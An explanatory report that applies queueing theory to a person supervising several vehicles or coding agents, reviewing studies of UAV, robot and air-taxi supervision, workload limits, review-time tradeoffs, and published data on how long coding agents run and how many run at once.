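Advice about the future can do more harm than advice about the present. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft with fixed times for reaching their targets. Each person used one of four displays in two sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. One display highlighted periods when several aircraft would need the operator at once and suggested rescheduling a target. In the busier session, people using this display scored significantly lower than people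 using any of the others, including a plain table of times. They spent their effort requesting delays to relieve bottlenecks that might never have happened, and treated a prediction for 15 minutes ahead as no less certain than one for the next 5 minutes. With only three people per display, the size of the effect is uncertain.

Some operators in the busier session had more work than they could manage. One concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to look after all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes without noticing, and missed six. Two operators are too few to show which strategy is better, but the outcome fits the theoretical result that an operator may do best by never serving some agents. Neglect also did more harm here, because targets were missed, than it does with most coding agents, which can usually resume where they stopped.

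## Did the models predict what happened when people supervised several vehicles?

One of the overloaded operators in the previous section left an aircraft circling for nearly five minutes because the operator had not noticed that it needed anything. The queueing models assume that operators always notice when a vehicle needs them. Studies of people supervising several vehicles show how badly this assumption can fail. They also test the models' predictions about waits, utilization and the best number of vehicles.

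### Where the aircraft's time went

Each operator in that experiment supervised four aircraft in two half-hour sessions, one busier than the other. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, used the recordings to divide the aircraft's waiting into three kinds.

| Kind of waiting | What the operator is doing | Mean per session | Standard deviation |
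|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | working on this aircraft's problem | 81.5 seconds | 57.6 seconds |
| Queue | finishing with another aircraft before turning to this one | 35.0 seconds | 43.4 seconds |
| Unnoticed need | unaware that the aircraft needs help | 263.7 seconds | 239.7 seconds |

Interaction waiting is part of the review time S, because the operator is already working on the aircraft. The other two kinds of waiting make up the waiting time W. Only 35 of those 299 seconds, or 12%, came from the queue that the models describe. Unnoticed needs accounted for 63% of the total across all three kinds in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

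The measurements are reported to more decimal places than their accuracy justifies. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) reconstructed each session from mouse clicks, aircraft positions, screenshots and an observer's notes. A wait began when, for example, an aircraft flew into a threat area, and it ended when the operator gave a command that solved the problem. Some waits were fixed penalties of 30 seconds for a missed target and 45 seconds for a missed damage assessment.

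A wait counted as interaction if the operator was working on the waiting aircraft, and as queueing if the operator was busy with another aircraft and then turned quickly to this one. All other waits counted as unnoticed, which could include cases where the operator knew about a problem and chose to put it off. The true unnoticed wait may therefore be shorter than 264 seconds. But the typical cases were real lapses, such as forgetting to fire and leaving the aircraft circling over its target.

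Automation shortened the waits but did not remove this problem. With the most automated of the four displays, software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. This display had the shortest total waits, but its users destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. The proportions of the three kinds of waiting did not differ significantly between displays, although three people per display is too few to rule out a difference.

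### Adding waits to the fan-out formula

Cummings and Mitchell put these waits into the fan-out formula, Z / S + 1, which assumes that no vehicle ever waits. Their version is

fan-out = Z / (S + W) + 1,

where W includes both queueing and unnoticed needs. In the busier session, this lowered the predicted capacity by 36% for the display with automatic firing and by as much as 67% for the others. The new formula also showed that people whose display warned of busy periods were beyond their limit with four aircraft, as their poor results suggested. The original formula had missed this.

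However, the revised formula is a flawed way to predict the best number of vehicles because it treats W as a measured constant, when W depends on how many vehicles the operator has. For the agents with 9-minute runs and one-minute reviews, the mean wait was 0.5 minutes with five agents, 2 minutes with ten and 10 minutes with twenty. With those waits, the formula gives capacities of 6.9, 4.0 and 1.8 agents, although only the number of agents differed between the measurements.

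The formula makes more sense if W is recalculated for each N until the two sides agree. Setting N = Z / (S + W) + 1 and multiplying out gives

N × (S + W) / (Z + W + S) = 1.

The left side is the average number of agents stopped at any moment, so the revised formula finds the number of agents at which, on average, one is stopped. In the example that is about six agents, which keep the operator busy 56% of the time. A seventh would still add 4.7 requests an hour, so six is a standard of service rather than the point where output stops rising. That standard may be right for aircraft that are in danger while they wait, but it is needlessly strict for coding agents working through a backlog.

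### Which formula finds the best team size?

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested the revised formula and three others against what people achieved. Twelve people sent simulated robots into a maze to collect objects. When a robot reached an object, the operator had to find a given city on a map, which stood in for identifying the object on video. After eight minutes the maze blew up, destroying any robots still inside. Each person worked with teams of two, four, six and eight robots.

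The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off, as a queueing model with one server would predict. Teams of six or eight brought out only about three more objects than teams of two, though they fetched them from deeper in the maze. They also lost more robots, because operators misjudged how long the robots needed to get out or had too many still working near the end. The researchers weighed objects collected against robots lost and put the best team size between four and six.

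A useful formula should give that answer whichever team size its inputs come from. None of the four did:

| Method | Predicted best team size |
|---|---|
| Average number of active robots (Olsen and Wood) | rises with the team measured; about 4 from teams of eight |
| Neglect time / interaction time + 1 | rises with the team measured; between 4 and 6 only from teams of six and eight |
| The same with waits added | similar from every team, but too low |
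| Performance during and between interactions (Crandall and colleagues) | 3 from teams of two, four and eight; 5 from teams of six |

The main reason was that neglect time, the counterpart of run time, grew with the number of robots. Interaction time was only 2.3 seconds shorter with eight robots than with two. People with two robots had spare time and used it to correct any robot that took an odd route, and each correction ended a stretch of neglect. People with eight robots left each one alone until it arrived. They also sent robots to more distant objects, which took longer to reach.

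Adding waits made the predictions more consistent because larger teams had both longer neglect times, which raise the prediction, and longer waits, which lower it. These effects offset each other here but may not in another task.

The same problem could affect measurements of coding agents. A developer with two agents may interrupt them to adjust their work, so the recorded run times will be shorter than the agents could manage unattended. A saturation point calculated from those times will be too low. It is safer to measure run times with about as many agents as the developer intends to use.

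Crandall and Cummings got better predictions from a simulation that used the full distribution of the recorded times, how people chose the next robot, and how long they took to choose. It reproduced the general trends in objects collected and robots lost, although its predictions were slightly pessimistic. It was least accurate when the researchers used data from two robots to predict the performance of much larger teams.

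### Radio calls for up to twelve air taxis

Radio calls suit a queueing model better than robots in a maze do, because a pilot can hold only one conversation at a time and each call has a clear beginning and end. Saephan and Sadler's NASA study, *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, used recordings of 12 licensed pilots who supervised 4 or 12 simulated air taxis flying between San Jose and San Francisco. Each flight needed seven calls to air traffic control.

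The researchers timed 1,117 calls and kept 1,075. Most of the others lacked the pilot's final confirmation, but in 12 the pilot had combined several calls or aircraft into one call, a shortcut that the queueing models do not include. The mean call took 14.6 seconds with four aircraft and 13.6 with twelve. They then simulated fleets of every size from four to twelve aircraft, running 1,000 half-hour simulations for each, to find out how often calls would fall due.

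Utilization rose from 0.28 with four aircraft to 0.80 with twelve, and the published mean wait rose from 5.8 to 56 seconds. The utilization figures are sound because the utilization law uses only the rate of calls and their mean length. The waits are less reliable because Saephan and Sadler calculated them with the formulas for M/M/1, an open queue with exponential service times, rather than taking them from the simulated queues.

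Their simulation, however, gave every call in a fleet the same length. By the Pollaczek-Khinchine formula, fixed service times halve the mean wait in an open queue compared with exponential ones. Real calls were nearly as regular, with a squared coefficient of variation of 0.16 with four aircraft and 0.13 with twelve, compared with 1 for exponential times. Saephan and Sadler justify assuming exponential times by saying that each call's length is independent of the ones before it, but independent times can have any distribution.

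The fleet was also finite. An aircraft that has just called will not call again for a while, so any wait is mostly due to calls from the other aircraft. We can estimate the effect with the closed-queue formula for fixed review times, choosing the run time that gives the published utilization.

| Aircraft | Utilization | Published wait (M/M/1) | Fixed call times, open queue | Fixed call times, closed queue |
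|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 5.8 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| 8 | 55% | 17.5 seconds | 8.7 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| 12 | 80% | 56 seconds | 28 seconds | 16 seconds |

On this estimate, the published waits are about three times too long. The closed queue doesn't match the simulation exactly either, because a simulated aircraft in the air keeps flying while its call waits. Two of the seven listed calls also occur at the same checkpoint, so one always has to wait for the other. That alone adds about 2 seconds to the mean wait, which brings the wait with four aircraft closer to the published figure.

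With twelve aircraft, the queue lengths in the simulation suggest a wait well below 56 seconds. By Little's law, a 56-second wait would mean an average of 3.3 calls in line, which is hard to reconcile with the longest line in each half-hour run averaging only 5.3 calls. A 16-second wait would mean an average of about one call in line.

Saephan and Sadler conclude that six to ten aircraft would keep a pilot suitably busy, based on earlier findings that performance suffers below 40% or above 70% utilization (the next section examines the upper limit). The pilots' workload ratings fit the upper end of this range. With twelve aircraft, the ratings were near the top of the scale and significantly higher than with four. But no pilot flew six to ten aircraft, so the recommendation is untested. The simulated pilot also starts each call as soon as it is due or, if busy, as soon as the previous call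 ends. Real pilots need time to switch between aircraft and may overlook a call, so waits could be longer than any in the table.

### A simulation that includes overlooked requests

*Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme, 2009) included the operator's delay in noticing requests in its model, then compared the model's predictions with new data. The simulation, called MUV-DES, has one operator and several streams of requests, some of which come from the vehicles. Once the operator has examined a vehicle's video, that vehicle cannot send another request of the same kind until it reaches its next target. MUV-DES therefore treats each such stream as a small closed queue, with one request that alternates between the operator and an imaginary second server representing the vehicle's journey to its next target.

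Other requests, such as those caused by a new threat on the map, arrive regardless of how many are already waiting and form an open queue. Operators also create work for themselves by rerouting vehicles that could have continued without help. A priority rule determines which request the operator handles next.

MUV-DES represents overlooked requests by adding a delay before a vehicle's request reaches the operator. The length of the delay depends on how busy the operator has been. Nehme assumed a U-shaped curve, with long delays for operators who are bored or overloaded and short delays for those who are moderately busy.

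To test the model, Nehme had 74 people each supervise five vehicles for ten minutes in an online game. Their main job was to find objects in the vehicles' video, which took about 25 seconds each time. Steering around a threat took about 3. There were three fleets:

- five identical aircraft;
- three aircraft and two slower underwater vehicles;
- two aircraft, two underwater vehicles and a high-altitude scout that needed only a click.

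Nehme first gave the model the run times and review times recorded for each fleet. The simulated averages for utilization, waiting time and score fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the observed averages. This was a fairly easy test, because the inputs came from the same people as the results, but it does show that a single-server queue can produce roughly the right waiting times from those inputs.

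A harder test was to predict results for the other two fleets using only data from the second. The predictions for five identical aircraft were again within the confidence intervals. For the fleet with the scout, the model predicted too low a utilization and too high a score. People with this fleet were less busy and spent longer on each video search, 27.6 seconds instead of 24.4. Many also put searches ahead of rerouting, but the model assumed the opposite. The predicted wait was accurate only because the errors in search time and task order cancelled out.

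Nehme then used the model to choose better fleet sizes, removing one of the five identical aircraft and adding an aircraft to the fleet with the scout. Nehme recruited 31 more people to try the new sizes.

| Change | Measure | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four identical aircraft instead of five | Mean wait | −11.9 seconds | −19.7 seconds |
| | Utilization | −8.6 points | −5.3 points |
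| | Objects found | −1.6 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| One more aircraft in the fleet with the scout | Mean wait | +9.0 seconds | +9.4 seconds (not significant) |
| | Objects found | about +2 | +1.5 (marginally significant) |

Waits and utilization changed in the predicted direction in the smaller fleet, but output did not fall as predicted, so the fifth aircraft may have added nothing to output. The new group had only 14 people, too few to be sure. Nehme compared them with the earlier participants, so differences between the two groups could also have affected the results.

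### Fleets with unequal review times

Nehme also used MUV-DES to find out how much search times can differ between vehicles before waits increase. In a simulation of one operator with three vehicles, Nehme lengthened one vehicle's searches and shortened another's by the same percentage, which kept the total work constant. Waits changed little until that percentage reached about 40%, when mean search times were 17, 28 and 39 seconds. Waits rose beyond this point, which Nehme proposed as a boundary for designers.

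The earlier results on variability suggest a gradual rise instead. Let e be the percentage difference, written as a fraction. The average of the squared review times then grows by a factor of

((1 + e)² + 1 + (1 − e)²) / 3 = 1 + 2e² / 3.

In an open queue with constant utilization, the mean wait grows by the same factor, an increase of only 11% at a difference of 40% but 67% at 100%. Moderate differences between vehicles therefore do little harm, and the harm grows gradually, without a threshold. Nobody tested this prediction on people.

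Another of the simulation's results follows from the simpler theory. For the five identical aircraft, doubling the time between searches cut the time spent in the queue by 47%, and halving the search time cut it by 71%. Halving the search time is equivalent to doubling the time between searches and then running the whole system twice as fast, which halves every wait. The 53% of queueing time that remained after the first change should therefore fall to about 27%, a cut of 73%. The small difference between 73% and 71% probably comes from threats and rerouting, whose times did not change.

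MUV-DES reproduced differences between people less well. Real waits varied more than simulated ones, which Nehme attributed partly to giving every simulated operator the same priority rule and the same average delay in noticing.

### When operators notice late

The evidence for Nehme's U-shaped curve is mixed. In all three fleets, people took longer to react to a new threat when they were busy 80–90% of the time than when they were busy 60–70%. When they had little to do, people with the second fleet reacted more slowly, but people with the scout reacted faster.

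Nehme also tried the model on older data from the maze task, with two to eight robots. When simulated operators noticed every request immediately, the model overestimated how many objects teams of four or more robots would collect. Including a delay in noticing requests improved the fit, but Nehme had chosen the size of the delay to match those data, so some improvement was guaranteed.

Overall, the studies support the queueing models on the general effects of load. Output levels off as vehicles are added, and removing a vehicle shortens the waits of the rest. The assumption that run times stay the same as the team grows was less accurate, and the assumption that the operator notices a stopped vehicle at once failed most.

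Unnoticed needs accounted for most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, but only 28% of the mean 39.5-second wait that MUV-DES produced for five identical aircraft. Queueing accounted for the other 72%. One likely reason for the difference is that a flashing alert told Nehme's participants when a vehicle had arrived, although some still asked for a more noticeable one. The comparison is also between an observed share and a simulated one.

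Another likely reason is the load on the operator, and a small change to the closed queue shows its effect. An agent that the operator has not yet noticed makes no progress, but it is not in the operator's line either. The recursion can therefore treat the delay before the operator notices as extra run time, replacing Z with Z plus the mean delay. If delays are independent of the queue, their spread does not matter, for the same reason that the spread of run times does not.

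Suppose that the developer with 20-minute runs and 5-minute reviews takes an average of 5 minutes to notice a stop.

| Agents | Requests an hour, noticed at once | Requests an hour, noticed late | Mean time in the queue, noticed late | Unnoticed share of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 0.8 minutes | 86% |
| 5 | 9.6 | 8.6 | 5.0 minutes | 50% |
| 10 | 11.9 | 11.8 | 20.9 minutes | 19% |

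The delay is 5 minutes in every row, but it reduces throughput by 16% with two agents and only 1% with ten. A developer with ten agents nearly always has another request to work on, so overlooking one for a few minutes hardly reduces output. The delay can still do harm if the request is urgent, and Nehme's data suggest that it grows when the operator is very busy.

With two agents, an alert that the developer always notices immediately would raise throughput from 3.9 to 4.6 requests an hour. Halving the review time instead would raise it only to 4.3.

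## What happens if the operator slows down as the load grows?

When an operator has many agents, noticing requests late reduces output only a little, but reviewing them slowly reduces it more. Once the operator is always busy, throughput equals 1/S, where S is the review time, so longer reviews lower it. Adding agents can therefore reduce the total work done if it makes every review longer.

### A review time that grows with the number of agents

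An operator who turns to an agent first has to recall what it was doing, and with more agents there is more to remember. Suppose that agents run for 9 minutes and that the review time in minutes is

S = 1 + 0.5 × ln N,

where ln is the natural logarithm. A review then takes 1 minute with one agent, and each doubling of the number of agents adds about 20 seconds. Josh Moody has suggested a logarithmic overhead of this kind, but the curve is an assumption. Researchers have measured very little about its true shape for software agents.

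| Agents (N) | Review time | Most requests an hour | Requests an hour, random times | Mean wait, random times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 minutes | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.8 minutes | 27.8 | 23.8 | 1.8 minutes |
| 6 | 1.9 minutes | 31.6 | 26.2 | 2.9 minutes |
| 8 | 2.0 minutes | 29.4 | 28.1 | 6.0 minutes |
| 10 | 2.2 minutes | 27.9 | 27.7 | 10.5 minutes |
| 20 | 2.5 minutes | 24.0 | 24.0 | 38.5 minutes |

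In the best case, throughput peaks at 31.6 requests an hour with six agents and falls to 24.0 with twenty. If run times and review times are exponential, the peak is flatter and comes at eight agents. In that case, twenty agents get about as much done as five, and each request waits over half an hour longer.

The best-case peak is at the saturation point, (Z + S) / S, but S now depends on the number of agents, N. Solving N = (Z + S) / S gives 5.8 agents instead of 10. Below that number, adding an agent increases the flow of requests by more than the slower reviews reduce it. Above it, the operator has no spare time for the extra requests, so adding an agent only slows the reviews.

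A peak requires S to keep rising as agents are added. If recalling an agent's work took a flat half minute whenever the operator had more than one agent, the ceiling would drop from 60 requests an hour to 40, but adding a twentieth agent would not lower it further. There is some reason to expect S to keep rising, since with more agents the operator returns to each one less often and has more time to forget its work. In the table, a full round lasts 14 minutes with six agents and 50 minutes with twenty.

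Before saturation, an operator can slow down somewhat and still gain from another agent. The developer with 20-minute runs and 5-minute reviews handles 8.3 requests an hour with four agents and 9.6 with five. That gain disappears if adding the fifth agent lengthens every review to about 6.4 minutes. A developer could check for such a slowdown by comparing average review times on days with four agents and days with five, provided the work was similar.

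Olsen and Wood's maze experiments provide a rough measurement of this slowdown. For the robots that could bounce off obstacles, interaction time was about 40% longer when people kept 4.4 robots active than when they kept 1.6 active. The assumed logarithmic curve rises by 41% over the same range. This is weak support for the curve, because the simpler robots showed the opposite trend and the researchers varied the robots' speed rather than their number.

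Indirect evidence also suggests that refocusing is part of the operator's load. Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson's *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios* analysed ten pilots who each supervised 12 simulated delivery drones. The time a pilot took to send a first new route, which includes the time to refocus, helped to predict all four kinds of workload rating the paper modelled. Because every pilot had the same number of drones, we can't tell from the data whether that time grows with fleet size.

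### An operator who slows down without rest

Review time may also depend on how hard the operator has been working. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, describe the operator by a state x between 0 and 1, which changes according to

dx/dt = (b − x) / τ.

Here b is 1 while the operator is working on a request and 0 otherwise, so x is a running average of how busy the operator has been, with recent minutes counting most. The constant τ sets how quickly older activity stops counting. If τ is 30 minutes and a fully rested operator works without a break, x rises from 0 to 0.63 after half an hour and to 0.86 after an hour.

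The review time S(x) depends on the state x when the review starts. Savla and Frazzoli have in mind a U-shaped curve, where people are slow when they have been idle or overworked and quickest in between. They took the shape from the Yerkes-Dodson law, the psychological rule that performance first improves with mental arousal and then declines.

Suppose S(x) = 1 + 5 × (x − 0.6)² minutes. A review takes 1 minute if the operator has lately been busy 60% of the time and 1.8 minutes if the operator has worked without a break. If τ is much longer than a review, x stays close to the operator's utilization, and throughput is x / S(x). An operator who never rests handles 33 requests an hour, while one who is busy 75% of the time handles 40, because the quicker reviews more than make up for the 15 minutes of rest.

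In this approximation, rest raises throughput only if a 1% rise in recent load lengthens reviews by more than 1% when the operator is near full utilization. Otherwise, the operator should keep working.

Suppose that 36 requests arrive every hour, whether or not earlier ones are finished. The operator can settle at 60% utilization with one-minute reviews. If fifteen extra requests arrive at once and the operator works through them without a break, reviews take longer and longer. With τ at 30 minutes, the operator clears about eleven of the extra requests in the first 73 minutes. By then each review takes 1.67 minutes, so the operator can no longer keep up with new requests and the backlog starts to grow. It never clears unless the operator stops for a while, even though the arrival rate hasn't changed.

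Savla and Frazzoli propose a threshold policy, in which the operator starts the next request only if x is at or below a fixed value and otherwise rests until x falls to that value. In the example the threshold is about 0.75, which means a pause of about 20 seconds after each review. The operator then handles 40 requests an hour and clears the 15 extra requests in about two and a half hours.

No other rule for releasing tasks can keep the queue bounded at a higher arrival rate than the threshold rule can. The proof is based on the time an operator needs to finish one task and return to the starting state. This cycle has a shortest possible length, which the threshold rule achieves. Any longer schedule that ends in its starting state can be divided into such cycles, so n tasks take at least n times the shortest cycle.

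The theorem assumes identical tasks that arrive at equal intervals. In a later paper, *Dynamical Queue-based Task Management Policies for Human Operators*, Savla and Frazzoli let the amount of work vary from task to task and found, to their surprise, that this variability increases the maximum throughput. In the earlier models, variability lengthened waits.

When agents stop while they wait, the backlog can't grow without limit, but too many agents can still keep the operator in the slow state. On the same curve, with 9-minute runs, the operator handles 33 requests an hour from twenty agents, with no time to rest, but 40 an hour from eight agents, with 22% of the time free. Limiting the number of agents has much the same effect as the threshold, and the operator doesn't have to enforce pauses while requests are waiting.

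It is uncertain how much of this applies to real people. Savla and Frazzoli call their experimental justification for the U-shaped curve "loose", and Frazzoli and Savla (2012), in *A Dynamical Queue Approach to Intelligent Task Management for Human Operators*, offer only "preliminary empirical evidence". The Yerkes-Dodson law, which dates from 1908, is also weak support. It originally concerned arousal, and researchers only later substituted workload. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control of Networked Unmanned Vehicles*, lists critics who consider the inverted U too simple to predict performance.

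### Slow to notice or slow to review

There is better evidence for a different slowdown, in which vehicles wait longer for the operator's attention when utilization is high. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, found this in an experiment with 74 participants, apparently the one in Nehme's thesis. Adding this relation to the simulation made it match the data more closely and improved its predictions for other fleets.

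These delays come before the operator turns to a vehicle, so they act like extra run time and leave the ceiling of 1/S unchanged. They also can't produce a peak in throughput. If adding an agent lowered utilization, the operator would notice stops sooner, but more agents with shorter delays would raise utilization, which contradicts the assumption. Slow noticing can flatten the curve of output against agents, but output can fall only if reviews become slower.

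### Where the 70% and 40% limits come from

Researchers who study people supervising vehicles often advise keeping utilization between 40% and 70%. For the upper limit, Saephan and Sadler cite a 1980 book by Rouse on models of human-machine interaction and a 1978 report by Schmidt on the workload of air traffic controllers. For the lower limit, they cite a 2007 experiment by Cummings and Guerlain.

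Schmidt's limit was based on delay. Lee, Kolling and Lewis report in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task* that Schmidt put service times from simulated air traffic control into a queueing model, and the average delay climbed rapidly as utilization went from 65% to 75%. Delay climbs this way for any busy server, human or not. In an open queue with exponential times, the mean wait is 1.9 review times at 65% utilization, 3.0 at 75% and 5.7 at 85%. The wait grows faster as utilization rises, with no sudden change at 70%. It grows more gradually for agents that stop and wait, so a limit based on delay in an open queue is too strict for them.

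Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 cruise missiles in flight. With 16 missiles, performance fell on three measures, as did the participants' awareness of the situation. The researchers proposed 70% utilization as the threshold. Lee and colleagues report that the same limit appeared again in 2010, when people supervised several drones with the help of planning software. This is evidence that overloaded supervisors perform worse, but because delay hurt performance in both tasks, the results don't show whether people worked more slowly or only reached urgent requests too late.

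A session average also doesn't show how the work was spread. A person who is busy for 70% of a 20-minute session may work for 14 minutes and rest for 6, or alternate 7 minutes of work with 3 of rest. In one of Saephan and Sadler's half-hour simulations with twelve aircraft, utilization was 80%, and the pilot made calls for eleven and a half minutes without a break.

Lee and colleagues tested whether this matters. They asked 28 volunteers to prevent collisions in a simplified air traffic task by choosing a speed for each new aircraft. Everyone was busy about 90% of the time overall, but the breaks ranged from 7.5 to 30 seconds, with longer stretches of work after longer breaks. The researchers calculated utilization from the start of each break, so it rose from about 33% to 90% as the stretch went on. The chance of an error followed a straight line:

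error rate = 0.235 + 0.136 × utilization.

That gives 28% at 33% utilization, 33% at 70% and 36% at 90%, with no sudden change at 70%. The four patterns of work and rest produced similar error rates, and errors did not build up over the session. This is some evidence against a lasting effect of overwork, at least within trials of up to 20 minutes. But utilization always rose with the time since the last break, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

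If the line holds for average utilization, an operator at 90% makes 23% more correct decisions an hour than one at 70%, despite the higher error rate. Working at 70% would be best only if each error did about 1.35 times as much harm as a correct decision did good. The right limit then depends on how much harm errors do, so an operator who approves deletions should aim for lower utilization than one who reviews drafts.

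There is less evidence for the lower limit. Hart found reports of steep drops in performance only for high workloads, and ran a long experiment with three low levels of work. Low workload did not necessarily reduce performance. Participants were distracted most of the time, but they also found things to do, and their utilization drifted towards a common level well above what the task required. The best performers either concentrated hard or stayed engaged by switching between activities. Hart's participants did better in some respects and worse in others than people in an earlier study at moderate workload.

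Saephan and Sadler warn that the ideal range may depend heavily on the application. For a developer with coding agents, 40% utilization rarely means boredom, because the rest of the day usually goes to other work. To stay under the 70% limit, the developer with five agents, who is busy 80% of the time, would have to drop to four, which lowers utilization to 69% but cuts throughput by 14%. That trade is worthwhile if a fifth agent causes enough slow or careless reviews, but the developer can't learn whether it does from a vehicle study.

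### People who work faster under load

Some people speed up instead. The air taxi pilots' calls took slightly less time with twelve aircraft than with four, mainly because the long calls got shorter. Departure requests fell from 20.1 to 16.8 seconds, while the short calls to report leaving an airspace barely changed. Saephan and Sadler found a similar trend in data from a 2018 drone study, where calls averaged 8.6 seconds with one aircraft, 8.2 with three and 7.9 with five. These differences are small compared with the variation between calls, and a scripted radio call requires little recall.

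In the experiments by Crandall and Cummings and by Nehme, operators also tended to handle tasks faster under load, so the direct measurements from vehicle studies point to faster handling more often than slower. None of these tasks resembled reading unfamiliar code, where the time needed to recover context could matter much more.

Shorter reviews raise the maximum throughput, but they may also be worse. Pilots in the air taxi study often used a wrong callsign or radio frequency with both four and twelve aircraft, so their faster calls do not prove that they became careless. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, by contrast, reviewers under pressure choose to check less thoroughly.

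### How long to spend on each decision

Srivastava, Bullo and colleagues treat review time as the operator's choice. In *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010), they studied how long to spend on each decision if accuracy is an S-shaped function of time. Accuracy rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) uses such curves for decisions with and without time pressure.

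To see what an S-shaped curve implies, suppose that every change an agent submits contains one fault, and that a review of t minutes finds it with probability t³ / (t³ + 4). For an operator who reviews without a break:

| Minutes per review | Chance of finding the fault | Reviews an hour | Faults found an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 67% | 30 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 87% | 20 | 17.4 |
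| 4 | 94% | 15 | 14.1 |

If 20 changes arrive an hour, the operator should spend 3 minutes on each. If 30 arrive, 2 minutes each is best, and the operator finds more faults in total although each review is less reliable. At higher arrival rates, shortening the reviews further reduces the total. With 60 changes an hour, an operator who spends 1 minute on each finds 12 faults, while one who spends 2 minutes on each of 30 changes and approves the rest unread finds 20.

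Speeding up under load therefore makes sense only until the operator reaches the steep part of the curve. Beyond that point, it is better to skip some requests, preferably those where a mistake would do little harm. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022) combines the choice of what to skip with a model in which service time depends on the operator's cognitive state, and thorough work on one task has to be weighed against the delay to the others.

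A hurried approval adds as much to throughput as a careful one. In the table, cutting review time from two minutes to one doubles the number of reviews an hour but reduces the number of faults found by 40%. An operator who reviews faster as the number of agents grows would need a count of the faults that surface later to tell whether the extra throughput is a gain.

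## Do coding agents lose most of their time waiting for people?

The vehicle studies timed both the vehicles and their supervisors. For coding agents, companies have published how long agents run and how many run at once, but no one seems to have published how long an operator spends on each request or how long agents wait for a response. Without the mean review time S, the closed-queue model can only give the threshold above which agents would lose most of their time. If three agents run for two minutes at a time, which is close to the average, they spend more than half of their time waiting for the operator to start or finish a review once the mean review takes longer than 65 seconds.

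### How many agents run at once

*Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, from Jellyfish Research, uses 30 days of Claude Code activity records, about 19 million rows, to count how many sessions each user had active in the same interval. Jellyfish sells software that companies use to track their engineers' work. At their busiest, 84% of users had one or two sessions active, 11.4% had three and 4.7% had four or more. Several sessions were active together in only 6.1% of more than seven million active minutes.

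Many of the users who never had more than one session active at once barely used the tool. Their median was 0.7 active hours in the month, compared with 32.5 hours for users who reached four or more sessions. But even the heavy users had a single active session for over 80% of their time. By contrast, the 14 regular parallel users whom Long and colleagues interviewed estimated that they did 45% of their coding with several sessions at once.

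Part of the gap may come from what Jellyfish counted. A session waiting for its user produces no activity, so the records probably leave it out. The count would then be closer to the number of agents running than to N, the total number the operator has. A developer with four open sessions, three of them waiting for an answer, would be recorded as having one.

If the heavy users always had four agents, the closed-queue formula could match their records only if reviews took more than twice as long as runs. Their agents would then have spent most of their time waiting. A simpler explanation is that these users normally had one or two agents and only occasionally four. Jellyfish suspects that limited attention holds people back, but it couldn't tell from its data whether users were busy with one agent while another waited. The researchers also couldn't see subagents, the helper agents that a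 session starts by itself.

OpenAI's researchers are at the other extreme. If their 25 hours of agent time per eight-hour working day, mentioned earlier, all fell within working hours, an average of 3.1 agents would be running at once. An operator can keep at most Z/S agents running on average, so each run would have to last at least 3.1 times as long as the review that follows it. The ratio could be lower if some agents ran overnight.

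### How long agents run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best data on run time. Anthropic measured turns in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

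Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* gives similar figures from different records: a median of 1 minute, 8 minutes at the 95th percentile, 27 at the 99th and 94 at the 99.9th. Jellyfish counted in whole minutes, with a minimum of one, so its median is the lowest value possible and is consistent with Anthropic's 45 seconds.

The queueing model uses the mean run time, which neither company gives. We can estimate it by assuming that run times are lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve). A lognormal fitted to Anthropic's median and its 45-minute figure has a mean of 1.8 minutes, and one fitted to Jellyfish's median and 99th percentile has a mean of 2.7 minutes. A mean run time Z of about 2 minutes is therefore reasonable for interactive use. Run times vary enormously, with a squared coefficient of variation of around 5 or 6, but if review times are exponential, the mean is the only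 feature of the run-time distribution that affects throughput and the mean wait.

Turns average 2 minutes, but a few run much longer. On the Jellyfish curve, the longest 1% account for about 18% of all running time. Most requests to the operator come from short turns, even though a good deal of the agents' work happens in a few long ones.

The true uninterrupted run time could be shorter or longer than these figures. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, and Anthropic does not list these prompts among the events that end a turn. If they don't end it, one turn can contain several short runs with waits between them. New users switch on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, so approval prompts could break up turns in most sessions. Users also cut some runs short. New users interrupted 5% of turns and experienced users about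 9%, so the agents could have run for longer than the records show, as could the robots whose operators had time to correct them.

Both datasets end by April 2026, and agents may well run for longer now.

### How often they stop

Anthropic also looked at why Claude Code stopped on its own. Claude Code stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of cases), get diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify an unclear request (13%), ask for missing credentials or access (12%), or get approval before an action (11%). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

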